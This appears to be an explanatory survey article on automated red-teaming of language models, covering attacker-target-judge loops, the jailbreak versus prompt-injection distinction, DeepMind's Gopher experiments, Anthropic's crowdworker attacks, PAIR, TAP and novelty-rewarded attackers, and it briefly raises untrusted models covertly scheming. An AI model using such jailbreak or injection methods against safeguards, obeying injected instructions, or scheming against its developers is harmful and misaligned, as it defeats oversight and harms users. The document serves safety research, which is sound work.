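# Language models that red-team other language models: what has been delegated, what skill it trains, and what it means for the order of handing over research

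## How one language model attacks another

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a real opponent does. Automated red-teaming uses software to do this. When the target is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and AI agents, that software is now often a second language model. Developers prompt or train it to write inputs that make the target fail.

*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) traces red-teaming to American military simulations of the 1960s, which tried to anticipate threats from the Soviet Union. A red team plays the adversary and tries to compromise a system, while a blue team defends it and repairs the gaps. The paper compares ordinary evaluation to running a program's existing tests, and red-teaming to discovering bugs and writing new tests for them.

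AI companies began red teaming with human testers and still employ them. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) lists manual, automated and mixed methods, all of which the company uses. People devise creative attacks, but they are expensive, and crowdsourced testers tend to fall back on templates, as Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues note in *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025). Software produces far more attacks, but according to OpenAI, it usually either repeated known attacks or found new ones that did not work.

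### Attacker, target and judge

An automated exercise needs a goal and three roles. The goal is the failure the attack should cause, such as a customer-service bot revealing a PIN it was instructed to keep secret. The attacker model writes the adversarial inputs. The target model receives them; when it trains against the attacker, researchers call it the defender. The judge decides whether an attack succeeded and may be a language model, a smaller classifier or a few lines of code.

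Purpura and colleagues describe how these parts work in a loop. The attacker turns the goal into a first attempt, and the target replies. The judge reads the reply and returns a verdict or a score. The attacker uses that result, often together with the reply itself, to revise its attempt. The loop repeats until an attack works or the attacker reaches its limit on attempts.

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes the attack in notation. The target M maps a prompt p to a response y, so M(p) → y, and a judge R scores the response. The attacker's work is split into two steps. One process draws a goal g, and then a model A turns the goal into a prompt, A(g) → p. The aim is an attacker for which R(M(A(g))) is high on average over many goals. The work is split this way because a language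 model can easily brainstorm hundreds of different goals, which supply much of the variety in the attacks, and the attacker then has to learn how to reach each one.

The simplest judges look for stock phrases of refusal and count every other reply as a success. Classifiers give a risk score, and a language model acting as judge compares the reply with written criteria. When success can be checked exactly, such as whether the reply contains a secret PIN, a short program is enough. One judge can guide the attacker while another counts the successes. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used the attacker's own model to give feedback during the attack and a separate judge, which took no part in the attack, to count the successes. With a single judge, an attacker could score well merely by finding inputs that fool that judge.

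### Test cases, jailbreaks and prompt injections

Suppose a company sells a chat assistant to public libraries. It has trained the assistant to be polite to readers and never to give away the ending of a detective novel.

- A reader asks what the assistant thinks of people who return books late, and it answers with an insult. The question is a harmful test case: an ordinary input, with no trick in it, that brings out a bad reply.
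- A reader asks who the murderer is and gets a refusal. He then wraps the same request in a made-up story, and the assistant names the butler. That is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its rules forbid.
- A reader asks for a summary of online reviews of a novel. One reviewer has slipped in a line telling any AI to recommend the reviewer's own book instead, and the assistant obeys. That is a prompt injection: text that makes a model follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them.

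The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. The US standards agency NIST's glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by mechanism. In a jailbreak, the system's own user tries to get around restrictions on its output. A prompt injection exploits how an application joins untrusted text to a prompt from a more trusted party. The injection is indirect if it arrives through a web page, an email or another outside source, as in the library example. It can also be direct. If the library had told the assistant to answer only in English and a reader persuaded it to use another language, the reader would have overridden a higher-ranking instruction. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's account of an attacker model of that name,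 uses "prompt injection" in this sense.

Developers use refusal training, classifiers and other safeguards to stop harmful use of a model. An injected instruction may ask for nothing harmful in itself, so a filter for dangerous content would not catch it. Beutel and colleagues had the same difficulty scoring attacks, because an injection can aim at anything the user did not want, even a reply in the wrong language, and no single harm classifier covers that range. They therefore had a language model write a separate success criterion for each goal.

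### Where an attacker comes from

The easiest way to get an attacker is to prompt an existing model. A standing instruction describes the task and the failure it should cause, and the model writes attacks. But models with safety training often refuse. In preliminary experiments for *ADVERSA* (2026), GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks.

Developers can also fine-tune a model, or train it further, on examples of attacks. The attacker in *ADVERSA* was a public 70-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned for about ten hours on one graphics processor. It had been trained on single messages, and in conversations of up to ten rounds it sometimes drifted from its objective or refused to attack.

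The remaining way is reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts, a reward function scores each one, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. For an attacker, most of the reward comes from the judge's verdict. This tends to produce effective attacks with little variety, because a model that has found one kind of attack that works gets no extra reward for finding another. Beutel and colleagues therefore added a reward for attacks that differ from earlier ones. In self-play, the target trains at the same time, so the two models improve against each other.

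Because a model may refuse to attack, developers often use a helpful-only model as the attacker, meaning an internal model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. Refusals also distort comparisons between attackers, since a capable model that refuses gets the same result as an incapable one that fails. Developers keep helpful-only models for other purposes too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes helpful-only snapshots that the company used to test for dangerous capabilities. Researchers outside the companies have to make their own. Panfilov and colleagues removed the refusals from 22 open models by further training before comparing them as attackers.

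Helpful-only models are convenient but not required. Wallace and colleagues used one in their controlled experiments but started GPT-Red itself from GPT-5.5. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) started from Qwen3-8B, a small public model.

### What an attack success rate measures

Results are usually reported as an attack success rate. This can mean the share of attempts that work, but more often it means the share of goals on which at least one of a fixed number of attempts works. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) complain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name doesn't make this clear.

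An attack's reported success rate can depend heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 4% and 50 tries, that is about 87%. Two papers could therefore report 4% and 87% for the same attack on the same target, if one measures success per try and the other measures success within 50 tries.

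The formula assumes that all goals are equally hard and that tries don't affect each other. Neither is true of real attacks. Three invented sets of goals show how much the first assumption matters. In each, a single try succeeds 4% of the time on average.

| Tries per goal | Every goal: 4% per try | Half the goals: 8% per try; half: never | 4% of goals: always; the rest: never |
|---|---|---|---|
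| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 10 | 34% | 28% | 4% |
| 50 | 87% | 49% | 4% |
| 100 | 98% | 50% | 4% |

Nobody can calculate an attacker's success rate over fifty tries from its success rate on one try without knowing how difficulty varies between goals. Researchers have not settled how to model that variation. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities, and treats repeated tries at one request separately from tries that each draw a new request. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) uses a log-normal distribution instead, and disputes earlier reports that success follows a clean power law in the number of tries.

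Tries also depend on one another. An attacker that sees how the target replied can do better next time. Wallace and colleagues found that, with equal numbers of queries, an attacker that refined its attempts in sequence succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts. Dependence can also make repeated tries less useful. In one run in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), each request had a single fixed wording and the target ran with almost no randomness, so a hundred tries amounted to little more than one.

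Repeating the same prompt is a surprisingly strong attack when the target model's outputs are made more random. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 supposedly harmful prompts to a Llama 2 model 50 times, with no jailbreak, and their judge found at least one success for 83% of the prompts. The best jailbreak in the study that supplied the prompts had scored 88%, under a different judge. Both figures probably overstate the danger because some of the prompts were nearly harmless. One, for example, asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

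The judge's errors can be larger than any of these effects. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into languages rare in training data. Its measured success rate was 96.0% when the judge searched for refusal phrases and 2.7% when the judge was a language model with detailed criteria. When the researchers read the final replies from one of the three targets, they found that 31 of 50 had translated the request back into English without refusing it or helping with it.

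A judge's small errors also add up over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly reports success on 1% of replies and its errors are independent, then after 50 tries per goal it will have reported success on about 39% of goals, even against a perfectly safe model. A judge can also err in different ways on different targets. For one try per goal, Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured success rate as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. In their worked example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

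Part of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition, while 23 gave none. They then used eight judges from those papers to score the same replies from two models. One judge rated the first model as more vulnerable and another rated the second as more so, while the human labels showed little difference between the models.

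Success rates are therefore generally not comparable across papers, and sometimes not even within one. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which a new method scored 89% and an established one 31%, but the new method had 392 replies per request in which to find a success, while the established method had one. A comparison that uses the same judge, goals and number of tries throughout is much more informative, provided the judge errs about equally on everything being compared.

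### The jobs in a red-teaming exercise

The loop covers only part of the work. A whole exercise involves at least five jobs:

- Choosing goals. Someone has to decide which failures matter. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, start from threat modelling, which asks what the risk is, whom it would hurt and who would cause it.
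- Inventing methods, meaning new kinds of attack. Human testers of OpenAI's DALL-E image generator, for example, discovered that "visual synonyms" got past its filters for sexual content.
- Writing attacks, which applies a method to a particular goal and target.
- Judging results. Besides scoring replies, this includes deciding whether an odd finding breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one. OpenAI warned that people will need more and more expertise to do it as models improve.
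- Fixing the target, through further training, better filters or changes to the product, and turning the findings into tests that developers can repeat on later models.

A model can take over one of these jobs while people keep the others. For example, it may write thousands of attacks using a method that a person invented, to reach goals that a person chose. Developers have delegated the jobs at different times.

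That history bears on sequencing, the order in which developers hand kinds of research to AI systems. The concern is scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues its own goals while appearing to do what its developers want. A model is untrusted if it is capable enough that its developers cannot rule out scheming. Some people propose that untrusted models should be given work in adversarial domains last. These are fields that require reasoning about how to defeat an opponent, such as security and red-teaming. But models already do some of this work. For example, GPT-Red writes attacks that OpenAI uses to train its production models.

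## 2022: the first attacker models

In early 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had a chatbot that ran on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. To find out how often the chatbot would offend people, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had Gopher itself write the test questions, as they describe in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Developers usually paid people to write such questions. Some researchers had already trained models to write test cases, but they had used about 50,000 hand-written examples.

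In DeepMind's announcement, Perez and colleagues cited Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users provoked Tay into posting racist and sexually charged tweets, and Microsoft withdrew it within 16 hours. The company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. Paid testers can write a limited number of questions, and DeepMind hoped that a model writing hundreds of thousands would miss fewer kinds of abuse.

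The target, the pretrained Gopher model, was easy to attack by later standards. DeepMind had not trained it to refuse anything, and each conversation began with a hand-written prompt describing a polite and inclusive assistant. The judge was a much smaller version of Gopher, with 1.4 billion parameters, that Perez and colleagues fine-tuned on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a collection of conversations in which paid workers had tried to provoke other chatbots. It estimated the probability r that each reply was offensive, and replies with r of at least 0.5 counted as failures.

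### Four ways to write questions

Perez and colleagues began with zero-shot generation, which means prompting a model without examples. They gave Gopher the heading of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue the list. The prompt contained nothing about attacking or offending. They collected 500,000 different questions, most of them small talk about work, family and hobbies. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of the questions, or 3.7%.

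For few-shot generation, they added five of these questions to the list before Gopher continued it. They picked the five at random, with probability proportional to e^(r/T), which favoured questions that had led to offensive replies. T controls how strongly the selection favours those questions. They set it to 0.1, which made a question with r close to 1 about 22,000 times as likely to be picked as one with r close to 0. The share of offensive replies rose to 7.7%.

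For supervised learning, Perez and colleagues fine-tuned Gopher on 90% of the questions that had drawn offensive replies and kept the rest to check the training. They went through the questions only once so that the model would not memorise them. The resulting attacker drew offensive replies 8.7% of the time.

Reinforcement learning started from that fine-tuned model. The attacker wrote a question, the chatbot replied, and the attacker received a reward of −log(1 − r), which grows as the judge becomes more confident that the reply is offensive. Any output without a question mark received −3. Perez and colleagues trained three versions, each with a different strength of penalty, described below, for moving away from the starting model. The most successful version drew offensive replies 42.3% of the time.

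To compare the methods, they took 2,598 questions from each, to match the number of human-written opening questions in the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue collection. They measured variety mainly with Self-BLEU, which scores how closely a question's wording matches other questions from the same method, so a lower score means more variety. They also measured the share of three-word sequences that were distinct.

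| Source of the 2,598 questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Distinct three-word sequences | Questions themselves offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% | 2.3% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% | 9.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% | 13.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% | 19.5% |
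| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% | 18.9% |
| Paid people | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% | 35.6% |

### Difficulty against variety

From zero-shot generation down to the weakest penalty in the table, every gain in offensive replies came with a loss of variety in the questions. Perez and colleagues called the rate of offensive replies difficulty, since a difficult test is one the target often fails. A developer wants questions that are difficult enough to imitate a determined opponent and also varied, because variety makes them more likely to turn up a failure nobody expected.

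The attacker with the weakest penalty had the highest attack success rate in the study, but most of its questions were on one subject. The word "invisible" appeared in 78% of them, typically to ask what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The chatbot tended to answer with plans to spy on people. After the first few hundred questions, more of them were of almost no use for finding new failures.

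The reward gave the attacker no reason to look for a second subject. To limit the repetition, Perez and colleagues trained it to minimise

α × KL + (1 − α) × L,

where L is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, which pushes the attacker towards higher reward. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here a measure of how far the attacker's next-word probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. The starting model wrote varied questions, so an attacker that stays close to it must write varied questions too. The three versions used α = 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3.

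A small change in α had a large effect, and an idealised calculation shows why. If training found the exact optimum for this reward, the attacker would write a question x with a probability proportional to

p₀(x) × (1 − r)^(−(1 − α)/α),

where p₀(x) is the starting model's probability of writing it. Take one question with r = 0.9 and another with r = 0. At α = 0.4, training would multiply the odds of the first against the second by about 32. At α = 0.3 it would multiply them by about 215. Real training only approximates this, but the direction matches the results. Between those two settings the share of offensive replies tripled and the share of distinct three-word sequences fell from 60.5% to 23.3%.

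The penalty therefore let the developers choose a point on the trade-off, but it did not remove the trade-off. Later researchers rewarded variety directly.

The loss of variety was avoidable. Perez and colleagues repeated the few-shot method with a 7-billion-parameter Gopher as the attacker. When they lowered T from 1 to 0.001, offensive replies rose from 5.4% to 13.4% while Self-BLEU stayed near 33. But the share of questions that were themselves offensive also rose, from 6.8% to 36.1%. Rude answers to such questions are less informative than rude answers to innocent ones, which an ordinary user might get by accident.

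With the strong penalty, the 280-billion-parameter attacker roughly matched the paid people on difficulty and variety. The comparison favoured the model in two ways. People had written their questions as openings to longer conversations with other, much smaller chatbots, whereas the attacker was trained against the same chatbot it was tested on. The classifier that supplied the attacker's reward also counted its successes, so some of the 42.3% may be inputs that exploited the classifier's errors. The classifier tended to rate whoever spoke first as offensive, because a person always spoke first in its training data. It initially flagged 3.5 times as many questions from the attacker as replies from the chatbot. Perez and colleagues corrected this by putting "Hello" in front of the questions when they scored them.

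A better argument for using models is that they found different things than people did. Of the 100 noun phrases in the attacker model's questions that most often led to offensive replies, 35 never appeared in what the paid people wrote. The model wrote half a million questions and the human collection holds only about 5,000 conversations, so part of the difference must come from volume, which was the reason for using a model.

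### Leaked text, phone numbers and long conversations

Perez and colleagues could look for a new kind of failure by changing the judge, the prompt or both. To find leaked training data, they kept the original 500,000 questions and replaced the classifier with a text search that flagged any reply sharing 13 consecutive words with a training document. The search found 1,709 such replies, including 821 in which the copied passage occurred only once in the training data.

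For contact details, they changed the heading of the list so that Gopher wrote 100,000 questions asking for phone numbers. They then did the same for email addresses, home addresses and US Social Security numbers, and used simple pattern-matching rules to check the replies.

- 3,206 replies contained phone numbers. Of the 2,790 different numbers, 479 were in the training data, including about 200 helplines and some private mobile phones. The chatbot sometimes gave a hospital's number as its own.
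- 11,683 replies contained email addresses, and 749 of the different addresses occurred in the training data.
- 1,006 replies contained Social Security numbers. Most were invented, and of the 32 that occurred in the training data, 31 looked like placeholders.
- One reply contained a home address, which appeared to be made up.

Finding a suitable prompt for a new failure usually took a few minutes.

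Some failures, such as bias, only show up when many replies are compared. Gopher wrote the names of groups of people and question templates with a blank for the group, and Perez and colleagues measured how often the chatbot was offensive about each group. It was offensive about white men and some other majority groups more often than about many minorities. The researchers suspected that the cause was the chatbot's introductory text, which asked it to be inclusive. Some of the groups Gopher proposed were unhelpful, such as gnomes and people who like brunch, so the researchers recommended that people review any bias found this way.

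Other harm builds up over a conversation. Perez and colleagues had the attacker and the chatbot take turns, up to eight each, and generated 4,000 dialogues with each method. When they prompted the attacker to provoke the chatbot, offensive replies tended to become more common as the dialogue went on. A reply was also more likely to be offensive if all the earlier ones had been, and they concluded that a system should end an offensive conversation early. That advice is sensible, but the correlation doesn't prove that one offensive reply causes the next, because conversations with seven offensive replies in a row are also the ones with the most provocative subjects.

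### Anthropic's human attackers

In August 2022 Anthropic published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), which describes a much larger exercise with human attackers. The researchers recruited 324 American crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attacks. In each attack, a worker talked with an assistant and tried to make it behave badly. At every turn the worker picked the more harmful of two replies, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers used the choices to train a preference model, which scores how harmless a reply is.

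The targets came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, and four types:

- a plain language model, with one example conversation to make it act as an assistant;
- the same model with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour;
- a model with rejection sampling, which generated 16 replies and showed the worker the two that the preference model rated least harmful;
- a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with the preference model's score as its reward.

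The larger RLHF models were harder to attack, as measured by the preference model's score, while the other types showed no trend with size. The models that used rejection sampling were the hardest to attack overall, though often because they were evasive.

The finding about RLHF and size is less secure than it sounds, because the score that improved with size was the one RLHF had trained those models to maximise. The workers' own ratings of success showed no clear trend with size for any type of model, but those ratings were noisy and could have hidden a real improvement. When three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, their agreement with one another and the original attacker was only 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The result is consistent with RLHF helping larger models more, but it doesn't establish how much.

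People also had trouble varying their attacks. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some repeatedly filled in the same template with different words. Anthropic paid most of them by the task, so they could earn more per hour by reusing a template than by thinking of a new attack. Training had given much the same incentive to the attacker model that kept producing questions about invisibility. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff found that the RLHF model would become abusive if asked to play a malevolent character. None of the released attacks used this approach.

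The crowdworkers cost at least $60,000, or about $1.50 per attack, and engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. Ganguli and colleagues, who by then included Perez, planned to compare human and automated attackers directly.

By December, Anthropic was already using models to write far more of its attack prompts. For *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) needed prompts that would draw harmful replies, so that they could train an assistant to give better ones. They had 42,496 human-written prompts. A model that had seen a few examples wrote another 140,335, and a model wrote 491,142 more for the reinforcement-learning stage. In total, models wrote about 94% of the prompts. Bai and colleagues did not report how many would have succeeded as attacks, so the figure doesn't show how good the models' prompts were.

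### What DeepMind delegated

Gopher wrote the questions, but people did most of the rest. They chose the harms and designed the four methods, though Gopher proposed the groups for the bias test. A classifier trained on human labels of what counts as offensive judged the replies. Software then sorted the 18,444 successful questions into 100 clusters by their wording, and Perez and colleagues read examples to work out what had gone wrong. They noticed, for instance, that the chatbot accepted improper premises, and they traced a joke about dyslexic people to 546 copies in the training data. They suggested repairs, such as deleting such jokes or adding an example to the chatbot's introductory text, but left retraining the chatbot to later work.

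In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) objected that this division left the hardest part outside the method: deciding what counts as a failure and building a classifier for it. They also argued that developers who have a good classifier can filter out bad replies directly, without searching for the questions that cause them. The first objection is right. The second depends on a classifier good enough to run on every reply, which Perez and colleagues didn't claim to have. They recommended using a weak classifier only to select candidates for people to check. Finding the failures also led them to causes that a filter would have hidden.

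In later work, people still set the goals, usually through the attacker's instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then ran 22,500 attacks in which they varied only the instructions and the target. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they explicitly defined harm. The researchers concluded that whoever writes the instructions limits in advance which harms an exercise can find.

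### Why writing attacks was easy to hand over

A classifier could rate hundreds of thousands of replies to attacks without anyone reading them, and its score could serve directly as a reward for training the attacker. Geoffrey Irving, who supervised DeepMind's project, said in the podcast interview *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (Filan, 2022) that his team already had software for training language models on human preferences. They replaced the reward and, as far as he remembered, changed almost nothing else. He said the classifier did not have to be accurate as long as it missed few real failures, because people could check the much smaller number of replies that it flagged.

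Each trial also took little compute. It was a short question and a short reply, and the chatbot started each conversation afresh, so DeepMind could run as many trials as its computers allowed. The attacker didn't need to research its target. Irving's team chose Gopher to attack Gopher partly because the attacker would be as capable as its target and share its knowledge. In one test, the attacker asked about a specific person or organisation whose email address the chatbot had memorised.

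Failed attempts also did no harm. More than 96% of the zero-shot questions failed, and Perez and colleagues could ignore them. In 2022 language models could do many things but few of them reliably, which ruled them out for most serious work. This hardly mattered for an attacker, since, as Irving put it, "you only care about the performance when it succeeds". It mattered more in the other jobs, because a judge that misses a failure leaves it in the product, and a bad repair can make the product worse.

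The same conditions help outsiders, who need only one attack to work. Perez and colleagues thought developers still had the advantage, because they could test before release, run unlimited queries, and use the model's weights and training data. Their search for leaked text depended on access to the training data, since an outsider cannot check replies against a private collection of documents.

All of this assumed that the score measured the right thing. Casper and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't by training an attacker to make GPT-3 state falsehoods. When they scored it with a classifier trained on an existing collection of true and false claims, the attacker learned to produce toxic nonsense that the classifier reliably labelled false. They got relevant results, mostly about American politics, only after people had labelled 20,000 of GPT-3's own statements as commonly known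 to be true, commonly known to be false, or neither. Even *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, published four years after DeepMind's paper, assumes that someone can supply a way to judge success for each new goal by the time the attacker is tested.

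## 2023 and 2024: attackers that revise their attempts and seek variety

In most of DeepMind's experiments, the attacker wrote each question without seeing how the chatbot had answered the last one. That was enough against a chatbot nobody had trained to refuse. By 2023 the main public chatbots refused plainly harmful requests, so a tester usually started with a particular request and looked for a wording that would get it answered. Refusals often show what the chatbot objected to, so human testers had always read them before trying again. In October 2023, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania had a model do the same.

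### PAIR: write, read the reply, revise

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, called their method Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, or PAIR. It treats the target as a black box, meaning that the attacker can send prompts and read replies but cannot inspect the model's internals. Given a request that the target should refuse, PAIR works as follows:

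1. The attacker model reads the request and a record of its earlier attempts, which is empty at first. It writes a short assessment of what to improve, and then a new prompt, P.
2. The target receives P, with no memory of earlier attempts, and gives a reply, R.
3. A judge reads P and R and returns a score S, which is 1 for a jailbreak and 0 for anything else.
4. If S is 1, PAIR stops and returns P. Otherwise it adds P, R and S to the record and goes back to step 1, for at most K rounds.

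The arrangement favours the attacker because it has a record of every earlier attempt, while the target receives each one as a new conversation. Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these loops in parallel for each request, with at most three attempts per loop, so PAIR could send at most 90 queries. The attacker was Mixtral, an open model with no special training for the task. People wrote its instructions in three versions, each relying on a different kind of persuasion.

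Out of 100 harmful requests, PAIR succeeded on 88% against the small open model Vicuna, 73% against Google's Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4. Successful attacks took an average of 10 to 33 queries, depending on which of these four models was the target. Against Vicuna, PAIR took about 34 seconds and cost about three cents per request, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers had cost about $1.50 per attack in 2022, successful or not. PAIR succeeded much less often against Llama 2 (4% of requests), Claude Instant 1.2 (3%) and Claude 2.1 (0%).

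Revising contributed less to these results than the method's name suggests. When Chao and colleagues let the loops run longer, successes were most likely in the first or second round, and in runs of more than 50 rounds the attacker tended to repeat itself. They therefore preferred many short loops, in which the attacker gets only two chances to revise. The written assessment also made only a modest difference. In one run against Vicuna, the full method succeeded 93% of the time. The rate fell to 87% without the assessment and to 76% without the examples that people had put in the attacker's instructions. The choice of instructions mattered even more, as the version based on role-play found 82 of the 88 successes against Vicuna.

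Larger models did not always make better attackers. GPT-3.5 succeeded on 69% of requests against Vicuna, a lower rate than Mixtral or Vicuna itself achieved as the attacker, though both are much smaller. Chao and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5's safety training and its trouble keeping to the required output format reduced its success rate.

PAIR's developers chose its judge by testing six candidates on 100 replies that three experts had labelled. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, 88% of the time, but it mistook 16% of the failures for successes. They picked Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, which made that mistake on only 7% of failures, although it missed 47% of the successes. This suits PAIR because a false success ends the search, while a missed one only leads to another try. If every failed reply had an independent 7% chance of being misjudged, 90 tries would almost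 always produce a false success. PAIR's 0% success rate against Claude 2.1 rules that out. Plain refusals are evidently easy to recognise, and the errors presumably fall on replies that are harder to classify.

A few months earlier, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, had used gradients from inside open models to search for a string of tokens that made a compliant answer more likely when added to a request. Their method is pure optimization, with no attacker model reasoning about why an attempt failed. The strings often worked on other models too. Chao and colleagues allowed the method about 256,000 queries per request.

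### Tree of Attacks: branching and discarding

Two months after PAIR, *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) turned PAIR's single chain of revisions into a tree. In its method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), the attacker writes four variations of every prompt it is still working on, and an evaluator model discards any that no longer ask for the same thing. In the library example, an attacker trying to get the murderer's name might drift into asking who wrote the novel, which the assistant would readily answer.

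The target replies to the remaining prompts and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. A 10 counts as a success and ends the search. Otherwise TAP keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts and starts another round, up to ten rounds in total. PAIR is the special case of TAP in which the attacker writes one variation per round and the evaluator discards nothing.

Mehrotra and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 harmful requests. Both used Vicuna as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator.

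| Target | TAP: success | TAP: mean queries | PAIR: success | PAIR: mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98% | 11.8 | 94% | 14.7 |
| PaLM 2 | 98% | 16.2 | 86% | 27.6 |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 12.4 | 81% | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 23.1 | 56% | 37.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |
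| Llama 2 | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |

TAP did better than PAIR on every target, usually with fewer queries. However, some of its lead on Claude 3 Opus may come from having more tries. TAP's settings allowed up to 340 queries, while PAIR evidently had a limit of 60, since it used exactly that many against Llama 2, where it never succeeded.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested the effects of branching and the check for drift by removing one at a time and attacking GPT-4 Turbo. Without branching, the success rate fell from 84% to 48%, even though they repeated the search up to 40 times per request to make up for the smaller number of queries. Without the check for drift, the success rate was 72% and the mean number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. They had expected the check to save queries. It probably also improved the success rate, because prompts that have drifted can score well and displace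 relevant ones from the ten that are kept.

GPT-4 both guided TAP's search and counted its successes, so some of those successes may be replies that GPT-4 scored wrongly. To check this, Mehrotra and colleagues labelled replies themselves, without knowing which method had produced them, and got qualitatively similar results. They also put Llama Guard between the target and the attacker to replace unsafe replies with refusals. TAP still succeeded on 96% of requests against GPT-4o, but the mean number of queries rose from 16 to 50.

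The attacker in these experiments was a 13-billion-parameter open model, far less capable than GPT-4o. A strong evaluator identified its promising attempts, and a procedure kept those and dropped the rest. This made up for much of the attacker's weakness without any training. Researchers still use TAP and PAIR. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) builds on TAP, and *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) uses PAIR as one of four attacks to test models that reason before they answer.

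### Rewarding novelty

PAIR and TAP stop at the first success, so they give a developer one attack per request. The attacker model's weights never change, so it also doesn't learn from the search. A developer who wants thousands of different attacks, to train or test the target, would be better served by an attacker trained to produce them. DeepMind had trained one with reinforcement learning in 2022, but its attacks lacked variety because most of the questions it generated were about being invisible.

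Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, likewise blamed such repetition on a reward that pays nothing for novelty. Their remedy came from research on curiosity in reinforcement learning, where an agent gets extra reward for reaching situations it has not met before. They trained the attacker to maximise the average of

R(y) − β × KL − λ₀ × log π(x) + λ₁ × B₁(x) + λ₂ × B₂(x),

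where x is the attacker's test case and y is the target's reply. The terms are:

- R(y), a classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is toxic.
- KL, the penalty that DeepMind also used for moving away from the starting model. It keeps the text natural.
- −log π(x), where π(x) is the attacker's probability of writing x. This entropy bonus is larger for unlikely test cases, so it rewards randomness.
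- B₁(x), which is lower the more x shares word sequences with the attacker's earlier test cases.
- B₂(x), which is lower the closer x is in meaning to those test cases. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and B₂ compares the embeddings.

The constants β, λ₀, λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each term counts.

Unlike the entropy bonus, B₁ and B₂ depend on a record of everything the attacker has written during training. An attacker that picks evenly among ten successful questions forever is quite random, so it keeps receiving the entropy bonus. But its novelty rewards fall with each repetition, until an eleventh question would be rewarded more than any of the ten. Consistent with this, the entropy bonus alone did not increase variety of wording in the experiments, while adding the reward for new wording increased variety of both wording and meaning. Raising the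 sampling temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, helped somewhat but much less than the novelty rewards. Changing the KL penalty only traded success against variety, as it had for DeepMind.

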